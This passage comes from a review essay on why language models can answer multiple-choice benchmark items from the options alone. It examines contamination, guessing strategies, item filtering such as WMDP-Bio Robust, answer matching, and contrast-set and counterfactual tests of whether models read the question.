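| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | Trained | 33.3% | 62.9% | 29.6 |
| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | Untrained | 32.0% | 34.4% | 2.4 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to contamination because the trained subjects improved far more than the others. They argue that if the models had been learning general shortcuts, both groups of subjects should have improved substantially.

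The experiment shows that contamination can produce high choices-only accuracy, but not that it did so in the models people use. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify exactly which test items those models saw in training. Training a model on a benchmark just before testing it also exposes the model to the items much more heavily than a few copies in a huge training corpus would.

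Memorized items don't account for all of the gain. LLaMA-2-7B also improved by 8.8 points on MMLU subjects it hadn't been trained on, more than a quarter of its gain on the trained ones. It must have learned something that carried over, such as what correct options tend to look like or how to respond when there is no question. The gain on untrained subjects may understate this learning, because shortcuts can differ between subjects. A model could learn how correct answers look in law without getting better at physics. A stricter control would have held back some items from the trained subjects.

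In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained models on growing numbers of test items from three benchmarks. Choices-only accuracy rose with the number of items, with a correlation above 0.9 on all three. Memorization would produce this correlation, but so would learning the benchmark's general clues. General clues alone can produce high accuracy on HellaSwag, where a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on only the options scored 87% on items it hadn't seen in training.

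The drop after replacing the distractors is also weak evidence. A model that had memorized the original set of options would do worse with a new set, but so would a model that picked the odd one out or guessed the question. For example, the apple core item loses its pattern if two of the containers become planets. The remaining accuracy is ambiguous too. The gold answer might look plausible on its own, or the model might have memorized it as a correct answer.

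Balepur and colleagues looked for memorization directly and found no strong sign of it. They used three prompts that include the question but give the model no way to tell the options apart:

- The question with the gold answer repeated under all four letters.
- The question with four letters and no text beside them.
- The question with no options at all.

In each case, the model has to name the letter of the correct answer, which it can only do reliably if it remembers the letter. Across four models, three benchmarks and three prompts, only one of the 36 combinations beat the majority-class baseline, and only slightly.

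This doesn't necessarily contradict Cao and colleagues, because the prompts test a narrower kind of memory. Balepur and colleagues point out that the prompts would miss a model that had trained on the items with the options in a different order. The prompts would also miss a model that remembers the answer as "an apple core" but has forgotten that it was D, because "an apple core" appears under every letter or under none. And because the prompts leave out the distractors, they can't test whether a familiar set of options helps the model recall the answer, which is the kind of memory that Cao and colleagues propose. The two studies agree about letters, since shuffling the options should have hurt models that depended on them. The studies also tested mostly different models, and the newer ones may have seen more test items.

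A better test would compare choices-only accuracy on a public benchmark with choices-only accuracy on new items by the same writers, in the same style and on the same subjects. If contamination is the main cause, accuracy on the new items should fall most of the way to chance. Neither study made this comparison. Contamination plausibly contributes, particularly on heavily copied benchmarks, but the current evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. The trained classifier's success on new items and the results on private exams both show that a solver can use the options to find the answer without having memorized the items.

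### What models write when they guess

Models that reason before they answer leave a written record, or trace, which might show how they guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 choices-only traces on ARC, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B. One researcher developed a set of categories over two rounds of reading. A second labeled 20 of the traces independently and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies, and a single trace could contain several:

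| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recognizes that an option is true | Accepting "need energy to survive" as true of all living things |
| Elimination | Rejects options that are false | Rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Names properties that options share or lack | Noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
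| Inferring the question | Guesses what the item asks | Deciding that the question is about getting reliable results |
| Shallow cues | Uses a surface feature unrelated to the subject | Picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

They also marked traces that didn't support the model's final answer, but these were rare. Shallow cues appeared in the traces, but the other strategies were more common overall.

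The researchers then checked which strategies predicted success. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the gold answer, and this was the only statistically significant result. The paper's text says that inconsistent traces also predicted failure, but its table gives a p-value of 0.067, above the usual 0.05 threshold. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. If the traces accurately reflect the model's reasoning, these results count against the view that shallow cues explain most correct guesses.

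Correct and incorrect answers differed most clearly in the questions the models inferred. When a model guessed the question and picked the gold answer, its guess had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it picked a distractor. The 83% is about twice the figure for LLaMA-2, but the two are hard to compare because LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item, while the newer models wrote one without being asked, perhaps mostly when the options made it obvious.

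Even when a model answers correctly and infers a question that matches the original, it may not have used that question to choose its answer. It could pick an apple core over a bottle or a can because the apple core is the odd one out, and then look for a question that fits. That question would probably be about decay, so it would match the original although it played no part in the decision. The two-step procedure gives better evidence on this point, because the researchers could replace the model's question with a random one and see accuracy fall.

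Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks on whether the traces are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Most models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance would predict. When given the traces, GPT-5 identified the option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for instance by duplicating the gold answer or replacing an option with "banana". In every case, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration.

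These checks rule out some kinds of unfaithful trace, but a model that chose first and made up its reasons afterwards could pass all three. It would keep its original answer and give reasons that point clearly to it. The altered items contain cues that are easy to notice and describe, and a model that silently changed its answer also passed. None of the checks tests for a subtle cue, such as a slight difference in length or phrasing, that affects the choice without appearing in the trace. The researchers accept that they can't prove faithfulness and treat the traces as "soft evidence".

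### Which strategies are shortcuts

Picking the "messiest" number and remembering the answer key are clearly shortcuts. Other strategies are harder to classify because they use some of the knowledge being tested.

*BenchMarker* gives the example of an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't break down or can't easily go into ordinary recycling, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. Either way, the model would get the item right without seeing the question, but only the second approach shows any knowledge of the subject.

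*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to detect shortcuts. Three language models answer each item from its options alone and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original. An item has a shortcut if the models pick the gold answer but guess the wrong question. GPT-5 as the judge agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation set, compared with 64% for a judge that never reported a shortcut.

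The rule is practical, but it can go wrong in both directions. A model that used a shallow cue and made up a matching question afterwards would look as if it had reasoned properly. A model can also use real knowledge and still guess the wrong question. For example, one ARC item asks which part of a pond gives small fish shelter, and the options are rocks, water, frogs and soil. A model that knows about ponds could pick rocks while guessing that the question was about places to lay eggs. This would count as a shortcut under the rule, even though the model had used some of the knowledge that the item tests.

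How well elimination works also depends on the item. Another ARC item asks for a fact about penguins, and the gold answer is that they can live in freezing climates. The distractors are opinions, such as that penguins make great pets. The item tests whether someone can tell a fact from an opinion, and a model that does so without the question is still using that ability. An item about the benefits of television has options that could all be true, including weather information, advertisements for toys and the toxic chemicals used in manufacturing. A model can't answer it by rejecting false statements, so it has to guess what the item asks. LLaMA-2 guessed that the question was about environmental problems and got it wrong.

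## Filtering and rewriting items that the options give away

If models can answer an item without the question, a benchmark maker can delete the item, rewrite its options, present them differently, or withhold them and grade a free-form answer. Only withholding the options reliably stops a model from answering from them, and it works for only some items.

### Deleting items

Cao and colleagues propose an algorithm called OPD for finding the items to delete. It works on one item and one model at a time:

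1. Shuffle the options four times to make four versions of the item.
2. Show the model each version without the question.
3. Count how often it picks the gold answer.
4. Flag the item if the count is at least *T*.

They introduced OPD as a test for contamination, so they tried it on items whose history they knew. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 5,000 items from HellaSwag and mixed these with 5,000 items from MMLU, which served as the clean set. Recall is the share of contaminated items that OPD flagged, precision is the share of flagged items that were contaminated, and F1 combines the two. The last two columns below are calculated, the first of them from the published precision and recall:

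| *T* | Recall | Precision | F1 | Clean items flagged | Items a blind guesser would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.7% | 76.4% | 0.802 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 83.0% | 0.797 | 16% | 5% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 92.1% | 0.714 | 5% | 0.4% |

An F1 of 0.802 is much better than the 0.558 that an earlier detection method reached. But at *T* = 2, OPD flagged clean items about as often as blind guessing would. A guesser with four options is right at least twice in four tries with a probability of

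1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.26

At stricter thresholds, LLaMA-2 triggered many more false alarms than random guessing would. It must have picked the gold answer consistently on some of the MMLU items, either because the options give it away or because its original training data included those items.

The precision also depends on the share of contaminated items, which was half in this mix. If only 5% of a benchmark were contaminated, the same error rates would mean that only about 15% of the flagged items were contaminated.

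A bigger problem is that the contaminated items all came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU. A model that trains on 5,000 HellaSwag items can learn the benchmark's general clues, as the trained classifiers did, so OPD may have been partly distinguishing the two benchmarks. It would be fairer to train the model on half of HellaSwag and use the other half as the clean set.

For deleting items, the cause matters less. If models keep finding the gold answer without the question, the item is poor evidence that they can use the question, whatever the reason. Cao and colleagues ran OPD with *T* = 2 on all 17 of their models and removed the items that it flagged. They don't say outright that a flag from one model was enough, but that is the natural reading. Under that rule, blind guessing alone would almost empty a benchmark, because the chance that an item escapes 17 independent guessers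 is

(1 − 0.26)¹⁷ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Many more items survived in practice. The number for ARC can be worked out from the published scores, since all 17 scores on the pruned version correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 460, and all but one of the original scores fit a total of 1,165. So about 39% of the items were left. Either the models mostly succeeded on the same items, or the rule required more than one flag. For C-Eval, too few items remained to report any scores.

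### Why scores fall after deletion

Nearly every model scored lower on the pruned benchmarks. Cao and colleagues report an average drop of 22.77 points on HellaSwag, but the drops in their table average 23.75 (22.77 is the drop for a single model, Yi-1.5-34B). They take the drops as evidence of how much answering from the options distorts evaluation.

Selection causes some of the fall. Suppose Ana, the student who always works from the question when she has one, takes a test with 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. She gets 95 of the easy items and 65 of the hard ones right, a score of 80%. Without the questions, she could still guess 60 of the easy items and 20 of the hard ones correctly. If we delete those 80 items and her accuracy on each kind stays the same, she gets 38 of the remaining 40 easy items and 52 of the remaining 80 hard ones right, a score of 75%. Her score falls by 5 points,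 although she never used a clue in the options. A fall after pruning therefore doesn't measure how much a model relied on the options in the ordinary test.

Pruning also changed the ranking on HellaSwag in an odd way. InternLM-2.5-7B, which scored 74.9% without the question, came second to Qwen2-72B on the full benchmark. On the pruned one it came first, with 62.5% against 59.5%, while LLaMA-3-70B dropped to 49.2%. InternLM may be good at this task. It may also have memorized items together with their questions, which this filter would miss.

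### Filtering with one model and testing with another

A filter can detect only the giveaways that its own models can exploit. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested how much this matters on 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One item is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code can recognize the real legal phrase without reading the question.

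Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of each item in eight random orders, without the question, and rejected the item if Haiku was right at least five times. Random guessing would be right that often only 2.7% of the time, so this filter rejects far fewer items by chance than OPD at *T* = 2. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing. The filter kept 8,128 items, about 68% of the exam.

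Haiku scored 20.4% on these items without the question. This is below chance because the filter removed the items that Haiku consistently guessed right and left the ones it consistently guessed wrong. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without the question.

A score above chance can also come from a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items and scored 29.2%. To correct for this, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the four accuracies. A model that ignores the content of the options must average exactly 25%. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four still scored well above 25%: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance.

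The filter found real clues, but it missed some. Without the question, almost all the other models scored much higher on the items it rejected than on those it kept. This fits the earlier result on GoldenSwag, where prompted models scored lower than on HellaSwag but a trained classifier scored higher. Benchmark makers who filter with today's models should expect stronger models to find clues in the remaining items.

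### A filtered biosecurity benchmark

Safety researchers have also adopted filtering. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. If the options give answers away, a model can keep a high score after losing the knowledge, so researchers may wrongly conclude that the removal failed.

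The options give away some answers in the biology part. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology items. The small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 items correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it still answered 39 of these correctly in every order when the question was removed.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore made a filtered version of WMDP-Bio. The project tested whether leaving text about biological threats out of a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of them. The researchers gave three other models the options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. They chose Llama 3.3 partly because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation for its score. They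 removed the 405 items (31.8%) that all three models got right and named the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

This rule is much more lenient than OPD's, because an item stays if even one of the three models gets it wrong. If all three guessed at random, only 1 item in 64 would be removed. If their correct answers were independent, about 14% would be removed. The actual figure was 31.8%, so the models largely answered the same items correctly. Subtracting the 405 removed items from each model's correct answers leaves choices-only scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the subset, which is close to chance. A stronger model might still do better, as GPT-5.6 did on the Ukrainian exam.

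The researchers then compared a model trained on all the data with two models trained on filtered data. All three saw the questions:

| Training data | All items | 405 removed items | 868 remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Removing the 405 items lowered the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points. It also made the safeguard, strong filtering of the training data, look less effective in absolute terms. The filtering lowered the score by 24 points on the removed items but only 9 on the remaining ones. In both groups, it eliminated about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

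Many of the 405 items probably require some knowledge of biology, even though a knowledgeable model can answer them from the options. If the items tested only cues such as length, a model wouldn't lose 24 points for not having read about biology. By deleting them, the researchers lost some informative items along with the bad ones.

### Rewriting the options

Deleting an item is wasteful when a small edit would fix it. Chandak and colleagues show an MMLU-Pro item about the change in entropy of an expanding gas. Nine of its ten options end in "J/K", and the correct answer is "0" with no unit. Adding the unit would remove the clue.

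Teachers have long had rules for avoiding such giveaways. *BenchMarker* uses a language model to check each item against 19 of them, such as that the distractors must be plausible, every option must fit the grammar of the question, and only one answer may be correct. GPT-5's verdicts matched human labels 81% of the time on benchmark items. Because most items comply with most rules, a checker that never reported a violation would have matched 74% of the time. A person therefore still needs to review the violations the model reports.

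Another common rule is that the options should be of the same kind. As an example of such a repair, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replace the car engine with a gas stove in the item on exothermic reactions. The change stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from guessing the gold answer, but it moved the misleading contrast to a distractor, the glass bottle. This is an improvement on one item with one model, and the editor had to know enough science to find a new correct answer.

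Large-scale repairs have often introduced new flaws. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model to make MMLU harder. Accuracy fell, but *BenchMarker* found that many of the new distractors were implausible and that some items now had more than one correct answer. When Ovcharov rewrote distractors in the Ukrainian exam, choices-only accuracy fell to 16.8%. A score that far below chance is also a flaw, because the options still carry information about the answer. A solver that noticed the pattern could improve its odds by avoiding the option that looked best.

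Test writers can keep the options from giving away the answer by using options that mean nothing without the question. LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, has four-option items with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements listed in the question. Ovcharov found that models scored at chance on these items without the question. The statements may still contain clues, though, and a model given the full question might judge them by their wording without using what the question asks about them.

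### Changing how the model sees the options

Nowak and colleagues change the option labels but not the wording. They propose using the format of their NonsenseQA experiment as a standard for ordinary benchmarks, with dashes as labels and answers written out in full. A second, smaller model then finds the option closest in meaning to the first model's answer. Across several benchmarks, this method cut the variation in accuracy when the options were reordered to about a third, with little loss of accuracy and about 3% more computing time.

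The method addresses bias toward particular answer letters and patterns in the solved examples. The model still sees the options, so their content can still give away the answer, and Nowak and colleagues didn't test for this by withholding the question. For example, an apple core listed with three containers stands out whether it follows a dash or the letter D. The matching step may also be less reliable when options differ by one word, such as "minor" and "various" transactions.

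*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) changes the format more radically by having many questions share one pool of options, from which the model has to assign an answer to each question. A model that saw only the pool might identify the correct answers, but it wouldn't know which question each one belonged to. The researchers can also delete some of the correct answers, allow the model to answer "none", and count how often it gives an answer anyway. This format probably requires more checking, because an option written as a distractor for one question might be correct for another.

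Researchers can also keep every item and correct for guessing afterwards. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items. It estimates each language model's ability and the appeal of each option. It also includes a term for guessing on items that are too hard, but this term describes only which *positions* a language model favors when it guesses. If an item's gold answer stands out because of what it says, the item will look easy. Distinguishing such items from ones that are actually easy would require data from prompts without the question, which Fei and colleagues didn't use.

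### Withholding the options

The last approach is to show the model only the question and grade what it writes. Chandak and colleagues call their version *answer matching*. A second language model receives the question, the gold answer and the first model's response, and checks whether the response means the same as the gold answer. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

They first tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can reliably check free answers. They compared each grading method with the program using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

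π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
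| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements in ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer by itself. The comparison favors answer matching by design, because the standard is whether the free answer is correct, and only the first two methods grade that answer. The low scores show that multiple choice measures something different from writing an answer, which is a problem only if the goal is to measure how well a model writes answers.

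For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The models that were best at matching answers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even small models came close. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was more than 20 points lower, and the ranking of models changed. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options.

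Part of the gap comes from feedback that the options provide even to a model that has read the question. On the entropy item, Gemma-3-27B incorrectly calculated 2.89 J/K from the question alone. None of the ten options is 2.89, so they would reveal the mistake to a model that could see them. Chandak and colleagues observed that models whose answer is missing from the options often try again or work through the options one by one.

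The main drawback is that many items can't be used without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer by itself, and other questions have several good answers. The two graders kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, which left 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and 493 of the 800 sampled from MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro sample came from a pool that a language model had already cut from 12,000 questions to 5,500. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so the remaining test leans towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers given at once.

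Free answers can also underestimate a model's knowledge. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied models compressed by removing some of their parameters. When asked when the Azores were discovered, one model correctly answered "Around 1427" before compression. Afterwards it answered "the 15th century", which was marked wrong, yet it still picked the correct date from a list of options. The beginning of its old answer was still its third most likely opening. This matters for safety tests because knowledge missing from a model's free answers may still be available to someone who asks in a different way. The example also shows that free answers are hard to grade, since 1427 is in the 15th century and the model's answer was therefore vague rather than false.

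## Answering without the question and ignoring the question

A high choices-only score can easily suggest that a model doesn't read the questions in an ordinary test. The argument has three steps:

1. The model answers many items correctly when the question is missing.
2. It therefore has a method that doesn't need the question.
3. It therefore uses that method when the question is there.

Step 2 is reasonable if the score is clearly above chance. The method could be a shallow cue, a memorized answer or a guess at the missing question, since all of these work without the question in the prompt. But step 3 doesn't follow without the extra premise that the model answers in the same way with or without the question, and a choices-only score is no evidence for that. Question inference is a clear counterexample, because a model doesn't need to infer a question it can read.

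In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) imagine a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If shown only the giveaways, the person has to rely on them, but if shown the whole example, the same person may still learn to do the task properly. Chandak and colleagues, who want to replace multiple choice with free answers, also accept that a model given both the question and the options need not exploit clues in the options.

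The traces that models write also provide some evidence, though it is weak, as it was for the choices-only traces. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read traces for the same items with the question included. The models no longer guessed what the question was, but they still recalled facts, eliminated options and looked for patterns. They also used shallow cues, usually to check an answer they had already worked out. For example, in one trace for a question about a turtle, the model remarked that some of the speeds were "too fast".

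So the argument fails as a proof, but its conclusion could still be true of a particular model.

### Items that a model gets right both times

Qwen2-72B's MMLU scores, 48.8% without the question and about 82.7% with it, put the overlap (the share of items that it got right both times) between 31.5% and 48.8%. They also limit the other three combinations:

| | Right with the question | Wrong with the question |
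|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 31.5–48.8% | 0–17.3% |
| Wrong without it | 33.9–51.2% | 0–17.3% |

The value of any one cell determines the others. For example, if the model gets 40% of the items right both with and without the question, it gets 42.7% right only with the question and 8.8% right only without it.

The bottom-left cell is the most informative. Adding the question turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least a third of the items, so Qwen2-72B can't have been ignoring the question on every item. The gap of 33.9 points is a net figure, because adding the question may also have turned some right answers wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge why AI agents failed, reports losses alongside gains for the same reason.

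The true overlap is probably towards the top of its range. *BenchMarker* found that models given the question were much more accurate on items they could also solve from the options alone. If the two kinds of success were unrelated, the overlap would be about 40% (0.827 × 0.488), so a positive relation would put it above that. Reliance on the options might explain such a relation, but knowledge of the subject would also produce it. A model that knows a lot about decay should do well on the apple core item with or without the question.

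Even a complete overlap wouldn't show whether the model uses the question. To find out, we would have to keep the options and change the question, as with the polynomial item. For instance, we could ask which of the four objects in the apple core item is most likely to shatter.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to replace part of the input instead of deleting it. An incomplete input is unlike the inputs a model normally gets, so if the model's answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or may just be that the input is unusual. The chat models that refuse to answer without a question are an example of how unusual inputs can change a model's behavior.

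### Keeping the options and changing the question

Balepur and Rudinger built their contrast set for this purpose, using pairs of items with the same options but different gold answers. They searched for these pairs in existing benchmarks because writing such items by hand is hard, and the new questions might differ in difficulty from the old ones.

One item in their collection asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, with "the sun" as the gold answer and "rainfall" as a distractor. Another asks what increases moisture, with "rain" as the gold answer and "the sun" as a distractor. Both questions can therefore use the same two options, "the sun" and "rain", but have different gold answers.

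To find as many of these pairs as possible, they treated the collection as a graph:

1. Each item is a point.
2. A line joins two items if the gold answer of each means the same as a distractor of the other. A program compares numerical representations of the two texts and requires a similarity of at least 0.85.
3. An algorithm picks the largest set of lines in which no item appears twice, called a maximum matching.
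4. Each line becomes two new items, with the two gold answers as their options.

The rule in the second step keeps the options plausible. If gold answers were paired at random, one might be a ratio and the other a whole number, and the form of the question would rule one out. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the new items with randomly paired versions, and all three found the new distractors significantly more plausible.

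The search covered 7,611 items from six commonsense benchmarks and produced 410 pairs, or 820 items. About four-fifths came from CommonsenseQA and QASC, and 79 items came from ARC.

A model that ignores the question can't beat chance on these pairs. Let *p* be the probability that it picks "the sun" when the options are "the sun" and "rain". It is right about the aerosols with probability *p* and right about the moisture with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

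[*p* + (1 − *p*)] / 2 = 1/2

It doesn't matter whether *p* comes from a clue in the wording, a memorized option or, if the options stay in the same order, a bias toward one letter.

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mixtral and Gemma. On the original items, the models with the highest full-prompt scores also tended to have the highest choices-only scores. If shortcuts had raised these models' ranks, they should have fallen when the shortcuts stopped working. The researchers compared the ranking on the original items with the ranking on the items where the shortcuts fail, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, only four pairs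 changed order in the first case and three in the second. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models is a "choices-only cheater".

### What a stable ranking can hide

Comparing rankings makes sense if the worry is that shortcuts affect which model tops a leaderboard. Rankings are much weaker evidence of how much any one model relies on the options, because the order would also be stable if all the models relied on them equally.

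Suppose two models both ignore the question on 40% of the contrast set. On the remaining items they use it, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their scores are

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62

The better model still comes first, and nothing in the ranking reveals that both ignored two-fifths of the questions.

Absolute accuracy is more revealing. Whenever a model gives the same option to both questions in a pair, exactly one of its answers is wrong. If it does this on a share *f* of the pairs, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − *f*/2, so

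*f* ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A model that scores 90% can have repeated its answer on at most 20% of the pairs, but a model that scores 70% could have done so on as many as 60%. A model can also repeat an answer without ignoring the question. It might read both questions and still choose "the sun" twice because it doesn't know what aerosols do. Balepur and Rudinger plot the accuracies but base their conclusion on the rankings. It would be useful to count the repeated answers directly, on questions that the model can answer without any options.

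The contrast set changes the options as well as the question, since each item loses its original distractors. Ben, the student, looks for clues in the options first and reads the question only if he finds none. In the original item, he would spot the apple core among three containers. But neither "the sun" nor "rain" obviously stands out, so he would read the question and probably do well. The search also favors gold answers that serve as distractors elsewhere, which are presumably the answers that stand out least. A high score on the contrast set therefore shows that a model can use the question, but the model might still ignore it when the original options contain a clue.

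Memorization could also produce a high score. The questions and their gold answers come unchanged from public benchmarks, so a model that remembers that the aerosol question goes with "the sun" will pick it from any list. It is using the question, but only to look up the answer. Such a model would be neither "knowledgeable" nor a "choices-only cheater", the two possibilities in the paper's title.

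Balepur and Rudinger acknowledge that their two-option test is easier than the original items, which have up to eight options. When they restored the original options to the same questions, the models ranked in a similar order. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since all 12 date from 2024 or earlier, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models.

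### A related test on newer models

The closest thing to a newer version is the pooling experiment in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, in which several questions share one list of options, as in a contrast set. Without reading the questions, a solver could at best identify all the correct answers and assign them to the questions at random. With *N* questions, each answer has a 1/*N* chance of going to the right one, so the average accuracy is 1/*N*.

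Gemini 3.8 Flash scored far above this limit:

| Benchmark | Questions / options in the pool | Limit without reading the questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pooled | Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3 / 30 | 33% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPQA | 5 / 20 | 20% | 81.2% | 88.7% |

It must have used the questions on most of these items. The result is less clear for weak models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.0% on the pooled MMLU-Pro, which is below the 33% limit for a solver that never reads the questions. But such a solver would have to pick out all three correct answers from 30 options to reach that limit.

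The researchers attribute the drop between the ordinary and pooled scores to elimination. A model can use the question to eliminate the options that fit it worst, so the drop doesn't measure how often a model ignored the question. They also checked that the longer prompt wasn't the cause. When they filled the pool with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on one reading test as it had in the ordinary format.

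Ben would also pass this test. He could not use any clue in the list to match an option to its question, so he would have to read the questions. Catching him ignoring the question requires keeping the original options, including the clue, and writing a new question that makes one of the distractors correct.

### Changing the premise and leaving the clue

Srikanth and Rudinger ran an experiment of this kind on natural language inference, where a system judges a hypothesis against a premise. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They picked test items that the hypothesis-only version or a simple word-counting model got right, since these were the most likely to contain clues. Then they rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

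In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction", which is now wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 of these items from SNLI, 50 for each way of changing one label into another. RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six changes but only 42% for the change from neutral to implied, so the paper's claim that accuracy was consistently above 70% isn't quite right. On another 300 items from a related task, RoBERTa scored about 75%. The word-counting model scored only 16% and 24.3%, even with both parts of the input.

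RoBERTa therefore used the premise most of the time, even on items chosen because their hypotheses probably gave the answer away. In a small group of items, though, it remained confident in the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input success an "agnostic warning sign", meaning that it shows a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not that it is.

Elazar and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale and got a more mixed result. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test replaces the premise with one taken at random from another item. An unrelated premise almost never implies or contradicts the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. The test takes the items that the model did not originally label neutral and counts how often its answer changes. A model that relies entirely on the hypothesis never changes its answer.

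The procedure needs no hand-written items, but it assumes that random pairs are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 pairs from each dataset and found that the expected answer changed in at least 92% of them. They dropped SNLI because only 70% of its new pairs were neutral. SNLI's premises are image captions, and two random captions often mention a man or a woman whom readers take to be the same person.

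They also trained models on one part of the input, so they could compare the clues in a dataset with the behavior of models that had the whole input:

| Dataset | Partial-input accuracy above the majority-class baseline | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | Up to 10.5 points | 97–100% |
| MNLI (inference) | Up to 26 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | Above 95% |

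Strong clues do not always lead models to rely on them. Models can do very well on the reading tests without the passage, yet these tests do not have the lowest figures in the last column, and models nearly always change their answer when the passage changes. On MNLI, models did rely on the clues. In the worst case, a version of T5 kept its answer more than half the time after the premise had become irrelevant.

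GPT-3 became less attentive when its prompt included solved examples. On MNLI, it changed its answer in 92.9% of cases with no examples and in 62.0% with three per label, although its ordinary accuracy improved. The contrast-set experiment used solved examples, but many of the newer choices-only experiments didn't, so the same model might rely on the options to different degrees in the two set-ups.

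Inattention also seems fixable in at least some cases. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so it evidently didn't need to ignore premises to score that well.

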